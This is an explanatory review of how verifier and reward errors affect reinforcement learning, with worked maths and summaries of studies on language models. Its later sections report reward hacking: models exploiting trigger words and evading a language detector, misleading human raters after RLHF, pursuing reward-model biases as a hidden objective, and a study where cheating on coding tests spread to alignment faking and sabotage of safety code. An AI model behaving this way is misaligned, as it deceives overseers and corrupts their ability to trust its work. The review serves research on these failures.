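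In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) worked out how verifier errors affect GRPO, a common algorithm that scores several responses to the same prompt and reinforces those that beat the group's average. The effect depends on *J*, the share of right answers the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If *J* is positive, the model moves towards right answers. If a verifier accepts 70% of both right and wrong answers, *J* is zero and the model has nothing to learn from. If it accepts 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, *J* is −0.2 and training makes wrong answers more common. When Rad and colleagues trained a language model to write code with simulated verifier errors, its accuracy rose for positive *J* and fell for negative *J*.

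They summarize the positive case as "rate, not fate", and estimate that training with a *J* of 0.5 takes roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect verifier. But their formulas imply a greater slowdown late in training if the verifier rejects some right answers. The share of wrong responses then eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*, where *t* is the number of steps, rather than 1/*t*². Cutting the share to a hundredth therefore takes 100 times as many steps instead of 10 times as many.

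### Undoing random errors

If the engineer knows *a* and *b*, a simple correction recovers the true reward on average. Wang, Liu and Li (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning with Perturbed Rewards*, replace the observed reward *r* with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - a}{1 - a - b}$$

If a verifier accepts wrong responses at a rate of *a* = 0.1 and rejects right ones at a rate of *b* = 0.2, the corrected reward is 1.29 for an acceptance and −0.14 for a rejection. Right responses then average 1 and wrong ones average 0, as they would with a perfect verifier. This applies the backward correction of Patrini and colleagues to rewards.

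The corrected rewards vary more, so learning needs more data. Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the data one learning algorithm needs, and this limit is proportional to 1/*J*². It is about twice as high when *J* is 0.7 as when *J* is 1, and a hundred times as high when *J* is 0.1.

When the error rates are unknown, Wang and colleagues estimate them by majority vote. They collect the rewards for the same action in the same situation, assume that the most common value is the true one, and count how often the others occur. On five Atari games with an error rate of 30%, this correction raised scores by 80.8% on average compared with training on the uncorrected rewards, although the score in *Seaquest* fell from 409 to 262. *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards* (2024) extends the method's table of error rates to continuous rewards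 and covers errors that change which behaviour earns the most.

Cai and colleagues offer a second correction that needs only the false-negative rate, *b*. It gives each accepted response a weight of *b* and each rejected one a weight of *b* − 1. With the same rates as before, the weights are 0.2 and −0.8. Right responses have an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones have an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. Training therefore pushes the model away from wrong responses and, on average, neither towards nor away from right ones.

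Both corrections assume that the error rates do not depend on the response. Cai and colleagues point out that real verifiers can break this assumption, for example when a particular phrase makes acceptance more likely, and that their formulas then correct only the average error. They tested a case in which the verifier wrongly rejected 5% of right answers in some formats and 45% in others. Uncorrected training lowered a small mathematics model's accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, while training with the corrections raised it to between 31% and 32%. The drop counts against "rate, not fate", since *J* was positive for every format. But the false-positive rate was 20% throughout, so no format made wrong answers more likely to pass.

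### An error the model can trigger

An exploitable error is a systematic error in a reward that the model can trigger through its responses. A small calculation shows how it differs from a random error. Suppose 98% of a model's responses are honest attempts, of which 60% are right, and the other 2% are padding, meaning long responses with no real answer. The model cannot predict which honest attempts will succeed, so their success rate stays at 60%.

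A random verifier accepts every right answer and 2% of all wrong responses, whatever they look like. An exploitable verifier accepts every right answer and all padding, and rejects every other wrong response. In one update rule that Rad and colleagues describe, each round multiplies the share of each kind of response by *e* raised to its average reward (times a step size, here 1), then rescales the shares so that they add up to 1. Under the exploitable verifier, padding earns 1 and honest attempts earn 0.6, so the odds of padding grow by a factor of *e*^0.4, or about 1.5, in every round. After *n* rounds they are

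$$\frac{0.02}{0.98}\,e^{0.4\,n}$$

which reaches 1 when *n* is about 9.7. Padding then makes up half of everything the model produces.

| Round | Padding, random verifier | Padding, exploitable verifier | Right answers, exploitable verifier | Accepted responses, exploitable verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 59% | 61% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 13% | 52% | 65% |
| 10 | Under 0.01% | 53% | 28% | 81% |
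| 15 | Under 0.01% | 89% | 6% | 96% |
| 20 | Under 0.01% | 98% | 1% | 99% |

Under the random verifier, padding receives an average reward of 0.02 and honest attempts receive 0.608, so padding disappears during training. An audit before training would barely distinguish the two verifiers, because the random one judges about 99% of the model's responses correctly and the exploitable one 98%.

The exploitable verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses at the start, which gives a *J* of 0.95. By round 10 it accepts 74% of them and *J* is 0.26, although the verifier has not changed. Accuracy collapses even though *J* never falls below zero. A positive *J* guarantees improvement only if every kind of wrong response has the same chance of passing.

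Padding spreads faster when the task is harder. If honest attempts succeeded 95% of the time, padding would need about 78 rounds to reach half of the output, and if they succeeded 20% of the time, about five. The speed also depends on the update rule. Rad and colleagues' rule includes a penalty for moving away from the current model, and in their equations for GRPO without the penalty, rare responses spread much more slowly. Under either rule, a response the model never produces keeps a probability of zero, which agrees with Turner's account of reward as a multiplier.

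### What no agent can learn from a corrupted reward

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) presents a general model of reward errors. In one real example, an agent trained on a boat-racing game scored highly by circling in a lagoon and hitting the same targets, but lost every race. In an imagined example, a house robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward.

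In their model, an agent moves between states, and each state *s* has a true reward between 0 and 1. A corruption function *C*, which can differ from state to state, turns this into the reward the agent observes:

$$\hat R(s) = C_s\big(\dot R(s)\big)$$

*C* returns 1 in the shower state, whatever the true reward is, and returns the true reward in ordinary states. Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward the agent collects than an agent that knows the truth.

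Their first result is that no agent can do well if any corruption is possible. Every true reward function has an opposite, in which a state worth *r* is worth 1 − *r*, and some corruption function makes the observed rewards the same for both. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both cases, and the more reward it earns in one, the less it earns in the other. So any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. The graders' marks had the same problem, since two different truths could produce the same marks.

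Everitt and colleagues then made the problem easier by adding assumptions: only a few states are corrupt, some states may be known to be safe, the agent can reach any state and stay there, and most of the risky states have fairly high true rewards. Even so, an agent that maximizes observed reward can have an average regret of 1 − 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of risky states. With 100 risky states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

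An agent that tries to maximize true reward can do just as badly if the observed reward is its only evidence of the true reward. Once it has visited every state, it settles on the one that the evidence favours, and it cannot find out that this state is corrupt.

Wang and colleagues note that their method doesn't contradict these results, because the errors they study are random flips that don't depend on the state. An agent that returns to the same state several times sees different rewards, and the most common one is usually right. The robot, however, gets the maximum reward every time it enters the shower, so a majority vote would still give the wrong reward.

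### Richer feedback and weaker optimization

Everitt and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is to let the agent learn about a state's reward from other states. An ordinary reinforcement learner observes a state's reward only while it is in that state, so if a corrupt state gives a falsely high reward, the learner gets no evidence against it. With information from other states, it can cross-check. For example, the robot could ask someone in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is a good idea.

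An agent can provably learn the true rewards if it can observe the reward of every state either from a safe state or from more than 2*q* different states, where *q* is the largest possible number of corrupt states. With *q* = 3, seven states are enough, because at least four of them give the correct reward and form a majority. Careful human evaluation in the laboratory could meet the condition, and so could stories that describe many situations. Watching a person act might not, since it mostly provides information about states close to the current one.

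The proof assumes that an error depends on where the agent is when it gets the information, not on the state being judged, which is reasonable for a faulty sensor. But if people misjudge the state itself, the agent gets the same wrong answer wherever it is, just as a majority vote preserves a bias that raters share. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that systematic human errors probably need different assumptions.

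Their second remedy, quantilisation, limits how hard the agent optimizes. Instead of going to the state with the highest observed reward, the agent picks at random among all states whose observed reward is at least δ. Suppose that 0.1% of states are corrupt and that, as in their easy environments, at least a share 1 − δ of states reach the threshold. Their best choice of δ is 1 − √0.001, or about 0.97. At least 3.2% of states then qualify, and at most 0.1% of all states are corrupt, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most about 3.2%. The average regret is at most

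$$1 - \left(1 - \sqrt{0.001}\right)^2 \approx 0.06$$

The limit rises to 0.19 if 1% of states are corrupt and to 0.53 if 10% are.

One experiment used a small grid with one corrupt tile, which showed a reward of 1 but was worth 0, and up to four good tiles worth 0.9 each. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, spent almost all its time on the corrupt tile and averaged a true reward of 0.009 with four good tiles. Quantilisation, which chooses at random among high-reward options, averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, with large differences between runs. With only one good tile and a reward threshold δ of 0.8, it averaged 0.05. Random choice protects the agent only if good options greatly outnumber corrupt ones.

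In the padding example, the nearest equivalent is to pick at random from the responses that the exploitable verifier accepts before training. Only 3.3% of these are padding, but ten rounds of reinforcement with the same verifier raise padding to more than half of the output.

### When to stop

Early stopping works in supervised learning because a network fits scattered errors late. It also limits optimization when a model is trained on rewards, but there it has to end training before the model's behaviour reaches a region where the reward and the intended target disagree.

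Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied when this happens. Goodhart's law says that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. In small simulated environments, such as grids and mazes of randomly connected states, they drew a true reward function at random and mixed it with another random one to make a proxy, the imperfect reward that the agent optimizes. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. Because the proxies were random mixtures, this figure does not estimate how often human-designed rewards fail in this way.

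Training on a proxy reward can first raise the true reward and then lower it, for a geometric reason. A policy, the agent's rule for choosing actions, corresponds to a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. All possible policies together fill a shape with flat sides. A reward function is a direction in this space, and the total reward rises as the policy moves that way. If the proxy and the true reward point less than 90° apart, moving in the direction of the proxy raises both. When the policy reaches a side of the shape, it has to slide along it in the available direction closest to the proxy. That direction may be more than 90° from the true reward, in which case the true reward starts to fall.

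The stopping rule follows from the angles. Let θ be the largest possible angle between the proxy and the true reward, and let φ be the angle between the proxy and the direction in which the policy is moving. The proxy then rises at cos φ times its maximum rate. The true reward is certain to be rising only while φ + θ is below 90°, which is the same as

$$\cos\varphi > \sin\theta$$

Training should therefore stop once the proxy's gain per unit of change in the policy falls below sin θ times its maximum. This threshold is half the maximum if θ is 30° and about 17% of it if θ is 10°.

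In Karwowski and colleagues' experiments, this rule prevented the fall in every case. It gave up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment, because it stops as soon as the reward would begin to fall under any possible true reward function within the angle θ. The loss was smaller when θ was small.

The rule works only if the engineer knows θ in advance, or at least an upper limit on it. If the real angle is larger than the limit, the result can be as bad as without early stopping. The engineer can't detect this from the observed reward. In the padding example, the share of accepted responses rises in every round while the share of right answers falls, so it would be best not to train at all. Scoring new responses with the same verifier would repeat its error, just as a validation set marked by the biased graders would repeat theirs. Karwowski and colleagues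 suggest estimating θ from a more expensive measure of the true reward, such as expert judgment.

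## What language models have learned from faulty rewards

The padding example and Karwowski and colleagues' mazes are simple enough to work out exactly. Language models are harder to predict because they learn a great deal from text before anyone rewards them. In *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) review 58 studies of errors in the verifiers used to train language models, and conclude that the harm an error does depends less on how often it occurs than on whether the model can find and reproduce it. The evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies that trained a model used one from Alibaba's Qwen family, mostly on mathematics.

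### Flipping rewards at random

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems and reversed the rewards for a random share of the questions, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0. When 40% of questions had reversed rewards, the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 test problems, rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%. The peak was 75.85% when all rewards were correct, and training failed when 50% of questions had reversed rewards.

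Both results agree with the analysis of *J* in the previous section, since *J* is 0.2 when 40% of questions are reversed and zero at 50%. Lv and colleagues offer another explanation, which is that responses with wrong answers often contain sound reasoning that deserves reinforcement. Memorizing the errors was also nearly impossible, because few questions can have come up twice before the scores levelled off. That happened within 150 steps of at most 128 questions each, which is at most 19,200 of the 57,000 questions.

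Other models tolerated less noise. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in the same study when 30% of the rewards were reversed, although the theory predicts only slower learning at *J* = 0.4. Llama did worse than Qwen even with correct rewards, and Lv and colleagues conclude that robustness to noise requires strong reasoning ability from pretraining.

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) ran a similar test on programming problems in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, with several runs for each noise level. The reward was the share of unit tests, small automatic checks of a program's output, that a response passed. Qwen3-8B scored 0.890 on held-out problems after training with correct rewards. Its score stayed within 1 point of that when they reversed up to 20% of the rewards, fell 2 points at 30%, and was much worse at 40% and above. With only 90 held-out problems and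 a few runs, the true loss at 20% could be as large as 2.9 points.

Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for whole questions because they expected errors scattered across individual responses to do little except slow training. Plesner and colleagues found that scattered errors were worse. Qwen3-8B peaked at 0.900 with correct rewards. With 10% noise, it peaked at 0.891 when they reversed the rewards for all responses to a problem together and at 0.864 when they reversed the rewards for responses separately.

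The difference probably comes from the way GRPO compares responses within a group. Suppose all eight responses to a question are wrong. Reversing the rewards for the whole group gives every response a reward of 1, so none beats the average and the model learns nothing from the question. Reversing just one gives that response a reward of 1 and the others 0. After GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, the rewarded response has an advantage of 2.6 and each of the others −0.4, which pushes the model strongly towards one wrong answer.

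Random errors can also reduce accuracy in a way that longer training doesn't reverse. In one study in Gupta and Joshi's review, which used a fixed training length and a penalty for moving away from the original model, random flips lowered accuracy by between 0.2 and 30.7 points depending on the model. Accepting wrong answers can do more harm than rejecting right ones. The code-writing model of Rad and colleagues reached 20.8% with correct rewards. With a *J* of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were rejections of right answers and 14.6% when most were acceptances of wrong ones. Faulty rewards for mathematics can also damage other abilities. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, uncorrected noise lowered a small Llama model's score on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

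A mistake in an answer key, by contrast, stays the same each time the question comes up. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes training on 2,048 questions, some with a wrong answer in place of the right one. Each replacement was the model's own most common wrong answer in 96 attempts, so the model could easily earn the reward. Qwen models improved on new questions even when almost every answer in the key was wrong. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new questions, which suggests they memorized the key, much as Zhang and colleagues' networks memorized random labels.

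*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) reports losses from the same kind of error. According to Gupta and Joshi, the loss over five mathematics tests grew from 1.5 points with 10% of the answers wrong to 9.8 points with all wrong. Zhu and Kang also checked a set of supposedly wrong answers and found that 16.4% were right. A model that seems to learn from a wholly wrong answer key may therefore be getting some correct rewards.

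### A word that earns the reward

The clearest evidence on exploitable errors comes from Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They trained models on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, which a program can always solve correctly, and built specific errors into the verifier. The table shows accuracy on 500 new sums after training.

| Verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
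|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
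| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Rewarding the word "python" left both models far worse than before training. They learned to write something that looked like Python code, followed by an invented output with an arbitrary number, rather than simply adding the word to their usual answers. Rewarding "Certainly" did less damage because the models put the word at the start of a mostly sound calculation. But once nearly every response earned the reward, right answers no longer earned more than wrong ones, and the models stopped improving.

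Egashira and colleagues use two quantities to predict whether training will stall or collapse. One is the trigger's frequency in the model's responses before training. The other is its conditional advantage, which measures whether responses containing the trigger are better or worse than the model's other responses to the same questions:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y \in S_t}\frac{r^*(y)-\mu}{\sigma}$$

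*Sₜ* is the set of responses that contain the trigger *t*, and *r*\* is the true reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the true rewards among all responses to the same question. Suppose a quarter of the responses to each question are right. A right response then scores 1.73 and a wrong one −0.58. A trigger's conditional advantage is 0.35 if 40% of the responses containing it are right, and −0.35 if only 10% are.

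To test this, they ran a separate training run for each of about 60 three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of OLMo's responses. In each run, the verifier accepted any response containing that run's phrase. The table shows four of the runs. With a correct verifier, final accuracy was about 0.9.

| Rewarded phrase | Frequency before training | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
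| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

Rewarding phrases that accompany right answers led to a plateau. Rewarding phrases that accompany wrong answers led to collapse if the phrases were common, but did no harm if they were rare, because rare phrases disappeared during training. When the rewarded phrase was "reason step by", the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

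Gupta and Joshi summarize the finding as a single number, conditional advantage multiplied by starting frequency. The four phrases don't fit that summary. Their products, in table order, are 0.033, 0.011, −0.008 and −0.017, but the third phrase had the best result. Egashira and colleagues name the two factors but don't multiply them.

In the padding example, a useless response spread from only 2% of the output, whereas "let me verify" disappeared from nearly 6%. Honest attempts never improved in the padding example, but here their success rate rose from about 20% to 90%, which removed the trigger's advantage. The same reasoning may explain the results when the verifier accepted wrong answers with "python" only some of the time. At 80%, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely. At 50%, the models did not exploit the error and learned almost normally, since a trigger that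 works half the time is worse than honest attempts once they succeed more often than that.

A verifier's overall error rate would not have predicted these results. When Egashira and colleagues narrowed the verifier's tolerance to accept near misses on only one side of the right answer, it made fewer errors at the start, but the models did worse, apparently because they learned to overestimate or underestimate. A verifier that rejected every answer in English was wrong about almost every right answer at first, but this only delayed learning. Qwen avoided rejection by switching to Chinese, and OLMo by learning to repeat English words in a way that made the language detector misclassify its answers.

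A reward error that the model never triggered did no harm, as Turner's account of reward implies. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, so it never triggered the error and learned normally.

Using a correct verifier on one step in every ten mostly fixed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required it on one in every two. Even then, the models usually kept using the trigger and learned to combine it with right answers. The results held across three repeated runs and on a model with 32 billion parameters, but they all come from one kind of arithmetic and from errors the researchers invented. Calculating the conditional advantage also requires correct answers and a guess about which trigger to look for.

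### Verifiers that people use

Real verifiers tend to make different kinds of errors. Gupta and Joshi report that on MATH-500, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of right answers, mostly because of notation or format, and accepted no wrong ones. A language model used as a judge rejected 16.2% of right answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. Accepting wrong answers is the more dangerous error, but it causes collapse only if the model in training discovers which wrong answers the judge accepts.

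Models don't learn to exploit every error in their rewards. The unit tests in a popular set of programming problems pass some incorrect programs. Training with these tests inflated a model's reward by 8.37 points, but the errors barely affected its accuracy on held-out problems, and the share of wrongly accepted programs didn't grow over 800 steps.

Models have found and exploited weaknesses in their judges. Some judges accept responses that contain no real answer but have certain superficial features. In one study in the review, training against such a judge collapsed in five of ten runs. Retraining the judge to reject the patterns it had wrongly accepted prevented collapse, but a new search found other patterns that it still sometimes accepted.

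As in the padding example, a verifier's error rate can change as the model learns. A verifier that worked without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong responses from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one. Those figures come from fixed models, however, and Gupta and Joshi know of no direct measurement of this change during reinforcement learning with an answer key.

### Gains from rewards that ignore the answer

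*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards raised its accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Gupta and Joshi add that the gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition, and that Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, which limits how far one training step can change the probability of each word. With the usual limit of 20%, further rewards have no effect once a word's probability rises above 1.2 times its old value, and further punishments have no effect once it falls below 0.8 times that value. A word with a probability of 0.9 can never reach the upper limit, because that would be 1.08. If random punishments push its probability below 0.72, further punishments have no effect, but random rewards can still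 push it back up. Words that were already likely therefore get a slight boost on average. This model often reasoned in a style resembling computer code, which suited these problems, and the boost would make that style more common.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes the Qwen model's gains from faulty rewards to contamination, meaning that its training text included the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could complete 54.6% of them, while Llama-3.1-8B could complete 3.8%. On newly created arithmetic problems, correct rewards improved the Qwen model beyond the best of 16 attempts by the same model before reward training. Random and incorrect rewards produced either no improvement or small, unstable gains. Contamination would explain how the model had access to the answers, but another mechanism would be needed to explain why faulty rewards led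 it to produce them.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) gives a third account, in which clipping is too weak to carry a signal and random rewards mostly change the model's entropy, or how evenly it spreads its probability over possible responses. On this account, the gains depend on the model's strength, and some models outside the Qwen family also gain. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) also emphasizes what the model can already do. It reports that two starting models changed differently when trained on the same responses with the same coin-toss rewards. When the prompts were random text, including a mathematics instruction also changed the effect of training.

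The disagreement is unresolved, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and settings. Lv and colleagues found that a related Qwen model did not learn when half the rewards were reversed, which makes the reward as uninformative as a random one.

Another reward in their study ignored the answer and gave the model a small bonus for each of 40 phrases typical of careful reasoning, such as "first, I need to". Accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 70.21%, nearly as high as with correct rewards, and then declined. The model kept reconsidering its work until it ran out of space, sometimes after it had already found the right answer. As in Karwowski and colleagues' simulations, the faulty reward helped at first and then did harm, and finding the peak required true answers.

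These gains are weak evidence that a model learns what its trainers meant. A model may improve under a faulty reward because pretraining taught it the task and almost any reinforcement brings that ability out. This may also explain how well Qwen models tolerated reversed rewards on MATH-500.

### Learned rewards and human raters

The rewards so far came from programs, answer keys or judges. A reward model that learns from human choices can also be wrong in ways that a language model exploits. The standard measurement is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023). They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimized language models to please the smaller ones and tracked the score from the large one. The score first rose and then fell, and they fitted two curves to it:

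$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the language model has moved from its starting point. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The first curve is for generating *n* responses and keeping the one with the highest reward, and the second is for reinforcement learning. Each method has its own α and β, which depend on the size of the smaller reward model.

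The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β and returns to zero at twice that distance, where no improvement remains. The second returns to zero at about 2.7 times the distance of its peak. Larger reward models gave higher peaks. Penalizing movement away from the original model worked much like early stopping, since it ended the movement sooner without raising the true score at a given distance.

The large model's choices were correct by definition in this experiment, so none of the harm came from raters' mistakes. The smaller reward models learned the preferences behind those choices imperfectly, and optimization exploited their errors. A reward model can therefore have exploitable errors even when every label it learned from is correct.

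In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave people a few minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long texts, and the programs it wrote, were correct. After reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model was better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the questions and 18.3 on the programs. The researchers did not train the model to deceive, but persuasive wrong answers earned more reward and became more common, as padding did.

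This result is consistent with training having only strengthened habits that happened to earn approval. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model could learn something broader. They trained a model on invented documents that described 52 biases of reward models, such as giving higher scores to particular details in particular kinds of answer. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the biases. The model also began to exploit the other five, although it had never been rewarded for doing so.

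The model had learned to do what it believed reward models favour, since learning a list of 47 habits wouldn't produce this behaviour. This is close to what Cotra calls playing the training game. But the researchers set out to produce such a model and supplied its beliefs about reward models. The experiment shows that a model can generalize from particular rewarded errors to its idea of the evaluator, but not how often this would happen in ordinary training.

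### Effects beyond the rewarded task

What a model has learned before reinforcement learning also affects whether it exploits a verifier it can tamper with. In one experiment described in Gupta and Joshi's review, researchers first trained six models on example solutions, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without the examples, two of eight models learned to cheat, and their performance only stalled.

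In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study from Anthropic, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) examined whether a model that learns to cheat on programming tasks also misbehaves elsewhere. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, through invented documents or its instructions, then trained it on real programming environments that Anthropic had used for its own models and that were open to such cheating. The model learned to pass the tests without doing the work. In situations unrelated to the tests, it also began to cooperate with malicious users, pretend to share its developers' aims, and sometimes try to sabotage code meant for safety research.

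Ordinary safety training with chat-style prompts made the model behave well in conversations, but it still behaved badly on longer tasks as an agent. The researchers chose environments they knew were exploitable and told the model how to exploit them, so the experiment doesn't estimate how often production training has such effects.

The study supports a less pessimistic reading, because the wider effects depended on how training framed the cheating. In some runs, MacDiarmid and colleagues told the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable. The model still learned to cheat, but most of the wider bad behaviour disappeared. They interpret this as a result of pretraining, which associates cheating with other kinds of misconduct. On this view, a model that learns to cheat against its instructions also becomes more likely to misbehave in those other ways, while permission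 to cheat removes the association.
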